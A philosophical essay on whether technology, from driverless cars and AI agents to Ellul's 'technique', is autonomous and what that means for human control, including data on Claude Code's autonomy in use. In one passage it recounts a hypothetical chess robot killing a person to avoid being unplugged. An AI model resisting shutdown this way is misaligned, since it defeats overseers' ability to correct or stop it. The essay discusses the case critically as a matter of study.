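# Instrumental and Ontological Accounts of Technological Autonomy, and What Each Implies for Human Control

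## What does it mean to call a technology autonomous?

The term "autonomous technology" has two uses. Engineers apply it to machines that do a job without step-by-step direction, such as self-driving cars. Philosophers and social critics have applied it to technology in general, which they believe has escaped human direction and follows its own course. Both uses bear on whether people can keep control of what they make, and it is easy to apply a conclusion about one to the other. Most of the argument belongs to the philosophy of technology, which studies what technology is and what it does to human life.

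Both uses of the word apply to a driverless car. Its owner enters an address, and the car steers, brakes and changes lanes until it arrives. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation, divides driving into three kinds of effort: strategic (whether, when and where to go), tactical (matters like overtaking and choosing a speed) and operational (split-second corrections of wheel and brake). The automated system takes over the tactical and operational work, and the user keeps the strategic part. Even where a ride-hailing fleet automates the choice of destination, it does so for purposes that a dispatcher has defined. On this description, the car is a tool that needs less handling than older ones.

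The owner of a driverless car chooses where it goes but did not decide that such cars should exist, and could at most have declined to buy one. A carmaker may say that its rivals would have built them anyway, and a city may say that it had to adapt its streets to the cars already driving on them. Someone who hears answers like these everywhere may conclude that nobody decided, and that driverless cars are part of a technological development that people carry out but do not direct.

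### The word and its move to machines

"Autonomy" combines the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and it began as a political term. According to the article *Autonomy* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), a city-state was autonomous if it had the authority to make its own laws and manage its own affairs independently of any foreign power. The word was a reproach when applied to a person. The chorus uses it of Antigone in Sophocles' tragedy, and the audience, according to the article, would have understood that she had put her own judgment above the laws of the city.

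Immanuel Kant made autonomy a term of honour when he defined it in 1785 as "the property of the will by which it is a law to itself". *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)* (Chiodo, 2021) starts from this passage. The opposite is heteronomy, in which the will takes its law from outside, for instance from the causal laws of nature. Kant's autonomous person chooses ends within a principle that all other rational beings could accept, rather than simply doing as he or she likes. Freedom, morality and blame all rest on this capacity.

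Kant also discussed a machine, the turnspit, which turns roasting meat by itself once somebody has wound it up. He argued that if human freedom meant only that we are moved by our own ideas rather than by matter, it would be no better than the freedom of a turnspit. The turnspit works without an operator, which is a good part of what engineers now mean by autonomy, but Kant used it as a model of something that lacks autonomy.

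The word "autonomous" came to describe cars as its meaning broadened. According to SAE International, researchers in robotics and artificial intelligence had long used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. Casual usage then extended it from decision-making to the whole operation of a system, until it meant no more than "automated". SAE's standard does not use the word, partly because many cars described this way depend on communication with outside entities, and partly because even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and follow their users' commands rather than governing themselves.

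Critics of technology as a whole kept much more of Kant's meaning but reversed the roles. In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) explains that to call technology autonomous is to deny that it is governed by an external law, which one would expect to be the human will. Jacques Ellul, the French critic whose work Winner builds on, bluntly stated what this seems to imply for people: "There can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy." Winner describes this as a one-for-one exchange, but the exchange holds only where people and technology would be deciding the same matter. A car's owner still chooses the destination when the car takes over the choice of lane.

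### Two readings at two scales

*Instrumental autonomy* is a machine's capacity to carry out a task set by people without their intervention while it runs. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, add that the machine's course of action must be determined at run time, in response to conditions in its surroundings. They give the example of a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers. It needs no help, but its programmer fixed every step in advance, and hardly anyone would call it autonomous. Instrumental autonomy comes in degrees. A garden sprinkler with a humidity sensor has more of it than one on a timer, since the owner need not switch it off after rain.

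*Ontological autonomy* is a technology's independence from people in its existence, its ends or its course of development. A technology can be independent in one of these ways without being independent in the others. A program that copies itself from computer to computer might persist with nobody tending it and still do only what its author wrote it to do. Another technology might need people at every moment and still develop in a direction none of them can alter. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg (2003) has this last case in mind in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?* when he remarks that an autonomous technology does not make itself. People are still involved, but the question is whether they are free to decide the next step or merely follow laws internal to invention and development.

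Johnson and Verdicchio describe how researchers use "autonomy" for a certain kind of computation, while the public takes the word in its human sense and pictures an entity with free will and interests of its own. People can then easily infer that no programming could control such an entity. The fact that a machine runs unattended does not support this inference, whatever turns out to be true of future machines.

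A claim that technology is autonomous can also differ in scale. At the *device level* it concerns one machine or program, and at the *system level* it concerns technology as a whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, the discipline itself is divided in a similar way. Writers schooled in the humanities, including Ellul and Winner, have tended to treat technology as a single "black box" and ask what it does to freedom, politics or culture, whereas analytic philosophers, mostly since the 1960s, have studied engineering practice and the things engineers make. The two groups can easily mistake a difference in subject for a disagreement. Wha-Chul Son's encyclopedia entry *Autonomous Technology* uses the bicycle as an example. Historians have shown that riders' changing idea of what a bicycle was for settled its modern design, rather than any inner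 drive to efficiency. Son replies that this doesn't count against Ellul, who was writing about *technique*, his word for the whole ensemble of efficient methods, and not about how any single device develops. The reply is fair as a point about scope, but if no device can count against Ellul's claim, the claim needs some other kind of evidence to support it.

People usually apply the instrumental reading to devices and the ontological reading to technology as a whole, but the other pairings also make sense. A single machine that kept itself running and pursued ends no one had given it would be autonomous in the ontological sense. Optimists about automation believe, roughly, that technology as a whole is autonomous in the instrumental sense, running more and more by itself while serving purposes people have chosen for it.

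"Instrumental" and "ontological" are not standard labels for accounts of technological autonomy, but two established contrasts are similar. The first is between tools and agents, and concerns whether a machine acts or merely functions. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent AI is a tool* argues that AI is a tool, and rejects describing people and machines as joint agents because that treats them as equivalent kinds of being. The second is between instrumentalism, the view that technology is a neutral means whose use and effects people decide, and substantivism, the view that technology carries values of its own and reshapes society by them. *In and Out of Control*, a study of Ellul's theory, classes Ellul and Martin Heidegger as substantivists. But substantivism is primarily a claim about values, and a technology could carry values without being independent of people.

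Heidegger's followers already use "ontological" in a different sense. *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) explains that, in this usage, an "ontic" inquiry concerns the concrete properties and effects of particular artefacts, while an "ontological" inquiry concerns what it is for such things to be at all and how technology shapes the way the world appears to people. Heidegger thought that modern technology makes everything appear as a stock of resources awaiting use. His claim is about how people understand the world, whereas ontological autonomy, as defined above, concerns only what depends on what.

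### Instrumentalism and its three beliefs

Most people are instrumentalists without having thought about it. Winner breaks the attitude down into three beliefs: people know best what they have made, they firmly control it, and technology is neutral, so its benefit or harm depends on how people use it.

Winner calls three beliefs about technology conspicuously reasonable, but gives grounds for doubting all of them. The first is that makers know their products, because they designed and assembled them, can take them apart, and work from tested knowledge. Aristotle ranked craft above mere experience because the craftsman knows why a thing works, while the experienced man knows only that it does. The second belief is that people control what they make, since they devise a tool for a purpose and keep the ones that serve it. The third is that a tool only does what its user wants, so praise and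 blame for the result belong with the user.

He challenges the belief about knowledge by pointing to the ordinary person's helplessness when a complicated machine breaks down. Specialists fare little better outside their own area. He challenges the belief about control by pointing to large systems such as weapons programmes, motorways and power networks, which seem to grow by their own momentum, and to the stream of unintended consequences. On neutrality, he asks who would maintain that the technologies of the industrial age were neutral towards the highest ideals of medieval society. Those technologies promoted some ends and destroyed others, whatever individual users intended.

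Some of these doubts are stronger than others, and one can be right even if another is wrong. No individual understands the whole of modern technology, but a driver who cannot explain a gearbox still gets to work, and specialists may know collectively what none of them knows alone. Ignorance makes correction harder but not impossible. The belief that technology is neutral is also less closely connected to the belief that people control it than it seems. Feenberg separates the two by asking of each theory whether it holds that technology is neutral or carries values, and whether it holds that people control technology's development or that it is autonomous. The answers give four positions.

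| | People control its development | Its development is autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology is neutral** | Instrumentalism | Determinism |
| **Technology carries values** | Critical theory | Substantivism |

A determinist, in Feenberg's sense, agrees with the instrumentalist that technology merely serves general human needs, but holds that society has to adapt to technological advances. A critical theorist agrees with the substantivist that every technical system brings a way of life with it, but holds that people can choose between systems. So showing that technology is not neutral does not settle whether people can control it. Feenberg frames the dispute over values as whether technology is more like money, which in principle fits any way of life, or more like a religion, which commits its adherents to one. Even if technology is more like a religion, people may still have a choice,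 since they can convert to a religion or leave it.

### Control, and how arguments about it run

In this report, control means the ability to get the outcome one wants from a thing and to correct it when it departs from that outcome. This definition is weaker than the one some of the literature assumes. Winner observes that Western thought about technology has relied on a single picture of power, the absolute rule of master over slave, and has made little use of gentler political ideas such as participation or consent. Anyone who understands control that way will find it missing almost everywhere. The weaker definition still requires both abilities, so a government that can launch a weapons programme but cannot afterwards change or end it has lost control of it.

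The definition also leaves open who has control and over which outcome. SAE International discourages the phrase "the driver has control" because engineers, lawyers and ordinary speakers mean different things by it, and because denying that the driver has control can wrongly suggest that humans have lost all authority. Passengers in a car with no steering wheel cannot choose the lane, but they may still be able to pull an emergency stop lever, and someone chose the destination. In a car that people can also drive, if the user asks for the wheel halfway round a tight bend, the system may hand over gradually because an instant handover would be dangerous. The user still has control, but with a delay.

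A *control argument* draws a conclusion about what people can do with technology from a premise about what technology is. Two such arguments have dominated the debate, and *Technology: Autonomous or Neutral* describes and criticizes both. The first holds that technology operates by its own blind laws, independently of human will, so nobody directs it. The second holds that technology is neutral in value and fully controllable, so control rests with the people who use it. Both imply that scientists and engineers bear little moral responsibility for their inventions, the first because no one could have done otherwise and the second because the users chose what to do with them.

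Neither conclusion follows from its premise alone. Each needs a further assumption linking the kind of thing technology is to what people can do about it, and writers tend to leave that assumption unstated. Existing independently of people does not by itself put a thing beyond their control. A river flows without human help, and engineers still dam it. If technology also developed independently of people, it would come much closer to being beyond their control, but the main difficulty then is proving that it does develop that way.

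A definition can settle in advance whether autonomous technology is under human control. Winner uses "autonomous technology" as a general label for every view on which technology is somehow out of human control. This suits his survey, but it makes loss of control part of the term's meaning, so loss of control cannot be a discovery about autonomous technology. The opposite error is just as common. Son reports the objection that the term contradicts itself, since technology is a neutral instrument and therefore under full human control. Instrumentalists who argue this way have already assumed human control in calling technology an "instrument".

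The biologist René Dubos, whom Winner quotes, wrote that technology cannot in theory escape human control, but that in practice it is "proceeding on an essentially independent course". If this view is coherent, then facts about what technology is do not settle what people manage to do with it. Seymour Melman, a critic of the American military economy, objected to this way of speaking. Men may be captives, he wrote, "but only of other men". He argued that describing them as captives of their weapons draws attention away from the officials who decide and makes it harder to do anything about them. Winner grants that such criticisms make a great deal of sense, but he keeps the idea of autonomous technology to raise questions that the more obvious ways of talking about politics and technology tend to leave out.

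## How can a machine be autonomous and still be a tool?

An instrumentalist can accept that some machines are autonomous, because engineers use the word to describe how a machine does its job, regardless of who chose the job. Sartor and Omicini (2016), in *The autonomy of technological systems and responsibilities for their use*, quote the roboticist George Bekey, who defined autonomy as the capacity to operate in the real world "without any form of external control, once the machine is activated", for extended periods and in at least some areas of operation. Under this definition, somebody still has to switch the machine on, and it may need help outside those areas.

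The US Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) includes limits in its definition of autonomy. The board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, defined autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. It added that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level. The board wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy, and thought that images of computers taking uncontrolled action were holding some of them back. Its remark about supervision describes how the military runs such systems, but the definition doesn't require supervision, so a machine could meet it with nobody supervising.

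Four years later, the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) described autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an entity authorized to act within specific boundaries. The board now excluded systems whose rules permit no deviation, which it called merely automated. An autonomous system has to devise possible courses of action and choose among them, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. Such a system can still be a tool because whoever delegates the decision still sets the purpose and the limits, as a manager does when letting a buyer pick any supplier below a certain price.

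Other definitions emphasise learning or internal organisation. Sartor and Omicini cite Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who tie autonomy to a system's capacity to learn what it needs to compensate for partial or incorrect prior knowledge. They also cite Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, for whom an autonomous system interprets its surroundings and acts partly from its own internal states, rather than merely reacting. Bekey's machine is independent of its operator, while Russell and Norvig's is to some extent independent of its designer, since it corrects what the designer got wrong or left out. These two kinds of independence can occur separately, since a pump can run unattended for a year without learning anything, and a program that learns quickly may still need its user's approval for every step.

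### Decisions at run time

Johnson and Verdicchio develop their run-time definition of autonomy by comparing the prime-number printer, whose steps are all fixed in advance, with a software agent that connects to a server and buys shares in the best company available. Its programmers have written the criteria for "best" into the code, but two companies can tie. In one version, the agent then messages its user and buys shares in whichever company the user names. In the other, it breaks the tie without help, for example by picking the first company in alphabetical order, the oldest or the newest, or by choosing at random.

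Nobody could work out either agent's purchases from its code alone, because they depend on data that arrives while the program runs. This makes both agents more autonomous than the prime-number printer. The agent that sends the message is less autonomous than the other because it also waits for its user to act.

The tie-breaking agent qualifies as autonomous even though putting two names in alphabetical order takes no more intelligence than finding prime numbers. A programmer chose that rule in advance, but which company it selects depends on the circumstances when the program runs, and that is all a "decision at run time" means in this sense. By the Defense Science Board's 2016 test, the same agent would probably count as automated, because its rules allow no deviation. Calling a product autonomous therefore tells people little about it unless they know which definition the speaker is using.

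Johnson and Verdicchio also develop their garden sprinkler into a robot with arms and wheels, which moves around all the gardens in the area, checks the soil in each, and carries water or turns on a nearby tap. The arms and wheels widen the machine's scope of action, which on their account raises its degree of autonomy, just as needing less intervention does. But a machine can have a wide scope and still need a lot of intervention, as would a robot that tended the whole neighbourhood but needed permission to enter each garden. Johnson and Verdicchio give no rule for ranking such a robot against a sprinkler that never needs permission.

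Engineers have often tried to rank machines by autonomy. *Normgiving Technology?*, by the philosopher Bruno Gransche, calls a ten-level scale from 1978 a kind of classic. At the first level, a person does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At the tenth, the computer does the whole job if it "decides it should be done", and tells the person only if it decides to.

In 2012 the Defense Science Board reviewed many military studies of levels of autonomy and recommended abandoning the levels. A system can be at more than one level at the same time, because some functions of a mission may need a person while the computer handles others. The division of work also changes between phases of a mission. The board objected most that the levels focus attention on the computer, when designers should be asking how the computer and its operator share the work. It advised against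 treating autonomy as an intrinsic property of an unmanned vehicle.

### Unpredictability and its limits

Autonomous machines are often hard to predict, and Johnson and Verdicchio think this feeds the public's fear of them. They attribute the unpredictability to what people do not know. Someone who buys a machine to avoid a chore stops watching it, and so no longer knows what input it has received. An owner who finds the garden robot gone can correctly guess that it is watering somewhere else, but not where. A person who had all the market data and applied the trading agent's criteria could work out which shares it was about to buy.

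Random tie-breaking makes prediction harder. An ordinary random number generator applies a mathematical function to a number such as the millisecond at which the program started. Anyone who knew the function and the exact time could calculate the output, but even the designer does not know the time. Another kind of generator sends photons at a half-mirror and records which of two sensors each one hits. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that no human can predict which sensor a photon will hit, yet they list this as another kind of ignorance. Their account covers the case only if "missing information" includes information nobody could ever obtain.

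People can control an outcome without being able to predict every step towards it. A casino cannot predict where a roulette ball will land, but it still makes a reliable profit. If an investor would be happy with either of two companies, it does not matter if the choice between them is random.

Johnson and Verdicchio also argue that a machine's unpredictability has limits. Designers determine what can influence a machine by choosing its sensors, and what it can do by choosing its moving parts. The owner of a Roomba robot vacuum cannot predict which way it will turn next but can be sure that it won't fly or climb the walls. They apply the same reasoning to machines that learn. The hardest case for their argument is a Microsoft chatbot that learned racial slurs from Twitter users and repeated them until the company took it offline. They write that the content of its tweets was unpredictable,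 but that the program did not learn new kinds of action, such as using internet banking.

They are right about the range of the chatbot's actions, but Microsoft did not want racist tweets, and the program's boundaries allowed them. Microsoft could stop the tweets by switching the program off, but by then it had already failed to get the result it wanted. Boundaries rule out some actions, but they secure control only if every action they allow is acceptable or someone can step in soon enough. A vacuum cleaner comes close to meeting the first condition, since the worst that usually happens within its limits is that it sucks up a piece of Lego.

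Boundaries are also less reassuring when they allow a machine to do many things. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, imagined a chess-playing robot that kills the person trying to unplug it, because it cannot play chess when it is off. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that such a robot would need sensors and moving parts capable of killing, and instructions for using them, all of which somebody would have had to supply. This is a good reply for a machine built only to play chess, but a weaker one for a program that can write and run its own code, because its designers have supplied a general ability rather than a list of particular acts. Johnson and Verdicchio themselves allow that an instruction may enter a machine's memory indirectly, through machine learning, in which case a designer may have made a harmful act possible without having thought of it.

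### Whose rules the machine follows

Some philosophers regard the phrase "autonomous machine" as a metaphor. Gransche argues that a machine remains heteronomous in Kant's sense however long it runs unattended, because its designers and users supply its goals and its criteria for choosing among options. He imagines that a truly autonomous car might refuse to go to Munich today because it would rather rev its engine and enjoy the vibration. Nobody would have any use for such a car. On this view, a machine called autonomous can be a tool because it is not autonomous in the way a person is.

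Gransche and his colleagues divide autonomy into three levels. *Normative* autonomy is the freedom to set, accept or reject purposes, *strategic* autonomy is the freedom to choose how to fulfil them, and *operational* autonomy is the freedom to choose the means, such as how hard to brake. An autopilot that follows a given route has operational autonomy, and one that also chooses the route has strategic autonomy. (SAE International's "strategic" effort, which includes choosing the destination, belongs to Gransche's normative level.) People can delegate the strategic and operational levels to machines but, in Gransche's view, not the normative one.

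Gransche thinks this argument also applies to a machine that learns. Such a machine can change its own criteria for choosing a route, but it does so according to further criteria, which also came from outside. Another objection is that people also get their norms from outside, from their parents, their society and the law. Gransche agrees, but says that a person is autonomous because he or she can accept a rule as binding or refuse it. People can even judge that a rule is valid for everyone and still make an exception for themselves this once, which he thinks no robot could do. His argument therefore depends more on a machine's inability to accept or reject its rules than on where those rules came from.

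Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, distinguish a normative use of "autonomy", which belongs to human life, from a descriptive use that fits tools. In the descriptive use, a tool becomes more autonomous as it takes over more features of human bodily action. A hand axe takes over none, because its user provides the energy, movement, aim and monitoring. Weaving machines and excavators have their own source of energy and carry out some routines. Some robots also solve problems within aims that people have set, and "semi-autonomous" ones set some aims themselves under human monitoring. Funk and Coeckelbergh treat full autonomy as hypothetical, and suggest that "tool" might be the wrong word for a fully autonomous machine.

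Funk and Coeckelbergh illustrate semi-autonomy with a social robot whose user keeps forgetting his door key. The robot records this in his profile and, without being asked, starts playing memory games with him, which serves the general purpose of helping him. The robot still looks like a tool, but its owner may not know what it will do next on his behalf. As Funk and Coeckelbergh describe the category, people always monitor such robots, but this description does not ensure that anyone in a particular household is paying attention.

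The moral philosopher Fiorella Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, treats control as the test of autonomy. She relies on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. The action must come from a way of deciding that responds at least moderately well to reasons, and the agent must have taken ownership of that way of deciding. Battaglia argues that machines can't properly satisfy either condition. She would say that a program that changes its plan when a user points out a mistake still doesn't respond to reasons in the relevant sense, because that means belonging to a community whose members demand justifications from each other and recognise each other's right to do so.

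Even if all these arguments succeed, they do not show that people control machines. A lorry whose brakes have failed on a hill has no will, gives itself no laws and responds to no reasons, yet its driver has lost control of it. Guidance control is control that agents have over their own actions, so a machine may lack it without anyone else controlling the machine. Battaglia does not claim that people do control machines. She concludes that they *ought* to keep authority over decisions about life and death, which nobody would need to demand if control followed from the nature of machines. She also warns that putting a person in the control loop is not enough, because that person may influence some parts of the system but not the ones that matter most.

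Gransche's argument does help show who might have control. If a machine follows someone else's rules, we can ask whose they are, and he points out that they are often not the rules of the people the machine affects. A car can be wholly heteronomous while its passenger has little control over it and its manufacturer has a great deal. But writing the rules is not enough to give the manufacturer control. It must also have foreseen well enough what the rules would lead to, or be able to change them in time. In 2012 the Defense Science Board connected more autonomous military platforms with new kinds of failure, including deaths from friendly fire, although by Gransche's standard those platforms were as heteronomous as any other machine.

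One also cannot infer from the argument how a machine will behave. Software that declines some of its users' requests looks a little like the car that refuses to drive to Munich. Gransche could reply that the refusal comes from rules the software's makers gave it or trained into it. He could say the same of anything else the software did, whether or not its makers welcomed it.

More instrumental autonomy can even mean more control. A drone that needs instructions is out of its operators' control if its radio link fails, but one that can return to base automatically still does what they want without human direction. The Defense Science Board listed this capability among the proven ones that the armed forces were not using enough.

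### How much autonomy agents exercise in use

If autonomy depends on how people and machines share the work, as the board maintained, the same program should be more autonomous with some users than with others. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers evidence from millions of interactions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. Its researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, the company's own programming agent. In traffic from other companies' products built on Claude, they could see only separate actions, of which they sampled 998,481. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the material instead of reading it themselves.

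The researchers measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth, even though Anthropic released new models during that period. The researchers argue that the time would have jumped with each release if autonomy depended only on the model's capabilities. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the users and their tasks were also changing. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

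Differences between users are more informative. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Newcomers tend to approve each action beforehand, so they have less reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the program run and step in when something needs correcting. Experienced users seem to have given it more autonomy without giving up control. The comparison is imperfect because they may take on harder tasks and the product asked for approval by default. An interruption also shows only that someone was watching, not that they noticed the problem in time.

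Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Johnson and Verdicchio used two trading agents to show the difference between asking the user and deciding alone, but Claude Code does both, sometimes within one session.

Anthropic concludes from these findings that the model, the user and the product together produce an agent's autonomy, so it is not a fixed property of the model. Anthropic's later *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports this with data from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Users thus kept most of Gransche's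 normative level, though the program made some of the decisions about what to do.

Claude Code did more work per instruction for experts than for novices. In typical sessions, a novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about twelve, where "expert" means someone who knows the task well, whether or not they can program. Part of this gap arises because experts bring different tasks. After adjusting for the kind and value of the work, the user's occupation, the month and the model family, the researchers found that each step up their five-point scale of expertise still went with 9% more actions. That amounts to about 40% more from the bottom of the scale to the top, a real difference but a much smaller one than the raw figures suggest.

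These results concern the autonomy that agents exercise, whereas instrumental autonomy, as defined earlier, is a capacity. Anthropic uses "autonomy" to mean how independently an agent operates in a given deployment, so it is partly true by definition that autonomy depends on the user and the product. The company also infers that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercise, which makes sense only if a model has some capacity that doesn't depend on who is using it. These claims are compatible if the capacity belongs largely to the machine and the deployment determines how much of it is used.

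This is good for human control to the extent that people can change the arrangement, for instance by withholding permissions, without changing the model. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In traffic from other companies' products, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. But people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones, so people supervised less where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

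The arrangement has changed since the February study. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an automated check reviews each action by default in place of the user, allowing safe actions and blocking risky ones. It also reports that the check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's tests. The manufacturer changed the default, and users who keep the new setting have a more autonomous agent than before, even if the model is the same.

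## In what sense could technology as a whole follow its own laws?

A trading program follows rules that its programmers wrote, but nobody wrote rules for technology as a whole, so anyone who believes that it follows laws has to explain where they come from. It is also hard to say what would follow these laws, because the word "technology" covers so much. Winner shows how its meaning has broadened by comparing two editions of Webster's dictionary. The 1909 edition defined technology as the systematic knowledge of the industrial arts, and the 1961 edition defined it as the totality of means by which a people provides itself with the objects of material culture. He finds even the later definition too narrow, since people now also apply the word to organisations and to ways of altering states of mind.

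Ellul (1954), in *The Technological Society*, made his claim about something just as broad, which he called *technique*. It covers organising an office or spreading propaganda as much as building an aircraft. He also counts magic, since a rite was a fixed procedure for getting a predetermined result from the gods. Technique in this sense is as old as humanity, but he did not think it had always been autonomous. The ancient Greeks, he writes, could have drawn many inventions from their science but chose not to, because they valued contemplation and moderation and despised manual work. His argument is about modern societies, which no longer restrain technique in this way.

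### How the most efficient method wins

The argument starts with what Ellul calls the automatism of technical choice. Once calculation or experience has shown that one method is the most efficient, people adopt it without really deciding anything. The comparison is often easy. Ordinary people can tell that one axe is better than another, he says, because they can see the result. Nobody could compare magical rites this way, since a failure might be the fault of the rite or the magician. He gives this as one reason tools improved from one generation to the next and magic did not.

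People who share no religion or political ideals can still agree on which axe is better. Competition also puts pressure on those who would rather not adopt a faster method, since a firm that keeps a slower one may lose customers to a competitor that switches. Thousands of separate choices then come out the same way without anyone coordinating them.

However, people can tell which method is most efficient only after they have settled what they want and which drawbacks they will count. A chainsaw fells a tree faster than an axe, but someone who also counts the noise may rank it lower. Early cyclists disagreed similarly about what a bicycle was for. Automatism begins only when such disagreements are over. Ellul would answer that in modern societies they usually are over, because people have come to accept efficiency itself as the measure, but he still has to show this.

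### How one solution calls for another

The methods people adopt cause new problems, and people usually solve these with further methods. Ellul calls this self-augmentation. In one of his examples, householders install units that wash kitchen waste down the sink, which saves housework but pollutes the rivers. Bacteria need a lot of oxygen to break down the waste, so people then have to find a way to add oxygen to the rivers.

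In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) borrows a longer chain of changes from Georges Seurat, who compared old factories with new ones. Manufacturers replaced pairs of machines with single bigger ones that produced as much for less money. They then linked the big machines in a continuous line and removed the stocks between workshops, which had kept a fault in one workshop from affecting the next. Without these stocks, information had to circulate through the whole factory, so manufacturers needed computers.

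Nobody in these examples aims at more technology. The householders want less work and the manufacturers want cheaper production. But the householders could go back to dustbins, and Ellul's argument works only if people hardly ever go back in this way. If the householders keep their sink units, the likely reason is that each household gets all the convenience of its own unit and adds very little to the pollution. This explanation depends on the householders' interests, which a council could change with a charge or a ban.

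Ellul states two laws of self-augmentation. The first is that technical progress within a given civilisation is irreversible. The second is that it tends to be geometric, because a discovery in one field leads to progress in several others. He compares technical progress to counting, where one can always add one more. He accepts that a particular technique may meet a barrier, as aircraft did at the speed of sound, but sees no such limit for technique as a whole.

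The geometric growth is supposed to come from combining techniques. Propaganda, for example, combined techniques of communication, psychology, commerce and authoritarian government. The arithmetic partly supports his claim. Ten techniques can be paired in 45 ways, and twenty in 190. If a combination can include two or more techniques, ten allow 1,013 combinations and twenty allow more than a million.

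But a possible combination becomes an invention only if somebody tries it, finds it useful and pays for its development, and neither money nor inventors multiply as fast as combinations do. Ellul later accepted much of this. In *The Technological System* he writes that invention has come to depend on investment as research has become more expensive, and that a weak economy can block invention.

Techniques do not combine without people, either. Ellul writes that human beings are "always necessary", but that almost anyone with up-to-date training can make the next discovery because earlier discoveries have prepared the way for it. This makes technique independent of any one person, but not of people in general. If one engineer turns down a project, another can take the job, but if every engineer turned it down, there would be no project. Ellul also predicts that people will be left merely recording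 the effects that techniques have on each other. This does not follow from their being easy to replace, since judges are replaceable too and still decide cases.

### Why Ellul thinks that no outside standard applies

Ellul argues in *The Technological System* that people do not give technique its direction from outside by passing laws, withholding money or objecting on moral grounds. By then he regarded technique as a system. According to the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique*, he meant a set of elements that have meaning only within the set and relate almost exclusively to each other, and in which a change to any element affects the whole.

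Many of Ellul's contemporaries wanted the state to control technology. Ellul replies that political decisions about technology originate with technicians, and that the state, because it is an organisation of power, will choose whatever increases its power. He thinks citizens are no better able to control technology. The scientist Lattès listed seven questions that people must be able to answer before they can judge energy policy. But energy is only one of dozens of these issues, and the leading experts contradict each other, so citizens who read more may find it harder to decide.

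Ellul's favourite illustration is a copper deposit at Cuajone in Peru, which was rich but very hard to mine. According to *The Technological System*, Peru turned to the Soviet Union in 1968. Soviet experts studied the deposit, reported that only the United States had the technology to mine it properly, and advised Peru to give the work to the Americans. In early 1970 the Peruvian government, which had expropriated a foreign oil company, was still hesitating over the contract. The case shows that a shared ideology could not make up for lacking the technology to mine the deposit. Technology determined which options Peru had and what each would cost, but the case does not show that technology made the decision, since Peru could have left the copper in the ground, as Ellul acknowledges.

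He claims that politicians who overrule technicians for political reasons always cause disasters "on the technological level". One of his examples is a bottleneck in France's atomic programme. Anyone who judges political interference by its technical results will naturally find that it fails. But a government that slows down its reactors for safety may have got what it wanted.

Ellul is more cautious about economics. He concedes that market booms seem to stimulate most technological research, but sides with the historian Maurice Daumas, who held that techniques evolve by an internal logic. Both claims could be true, because existing techniques may determine what engineers could develop next while investors decide which of those possibilities to fund. In that case the internal logic would be real but would not by itself determine which techniques get developed.

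In Ellul's view, morality has even less influence, because technicians regard it as a private matter. *The Technological System* cites a 1961 survey in which students at France's elite scientific schools almost unanimously saw no value in philosophy, and valued French lessons only as a help in writing reports. The survey is weak evidence of how those students would respond to a moral objection to their work. Ellul also mentions the biologists around Paul Berg and at the Asilomar conference, who demanded a halt to research in 1974 and 1975 when they realised what it might lead to. He uses them to show that science is not neutral, but they are also evidence against his view of morality, because they show that researchers can apply a moral standard to their own field.

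Ellul's claim about legitimacy is more original. He writes that people used to justify their actions by appealing to some higher value, but now regard anything technical as already justified. They even build a new morality out of the virtues that technical work requires, such as precision and diligence. He concludes that people themselves grant the technological system its autonomy by accepting it as legitimate.

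### An entity or a pattern in what people do

If people grant technique its autonomy, it cannot be an independent being that took control from them. Yet Ellul sometimes writes as if it were. In *The Technological Society* he calls technique a "blind force" and "a hybrid but not sterile being", with a life independent of human decisions. The later book describes it as mapping its own route and compares it to an organism.

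Ellul is much more sober in other passages. After comparing a computerised factory to a body with a brain, he adds that this is only a simile and that the structure "is not alive in any way". It cannot run without trained and attentive people who will not strike or sabotage it. He also says that technicians embody the system, denies that he is describing a struggle between two divinities called Morality and Technology, and calls the idea of a rivalry between man and computer stupid.

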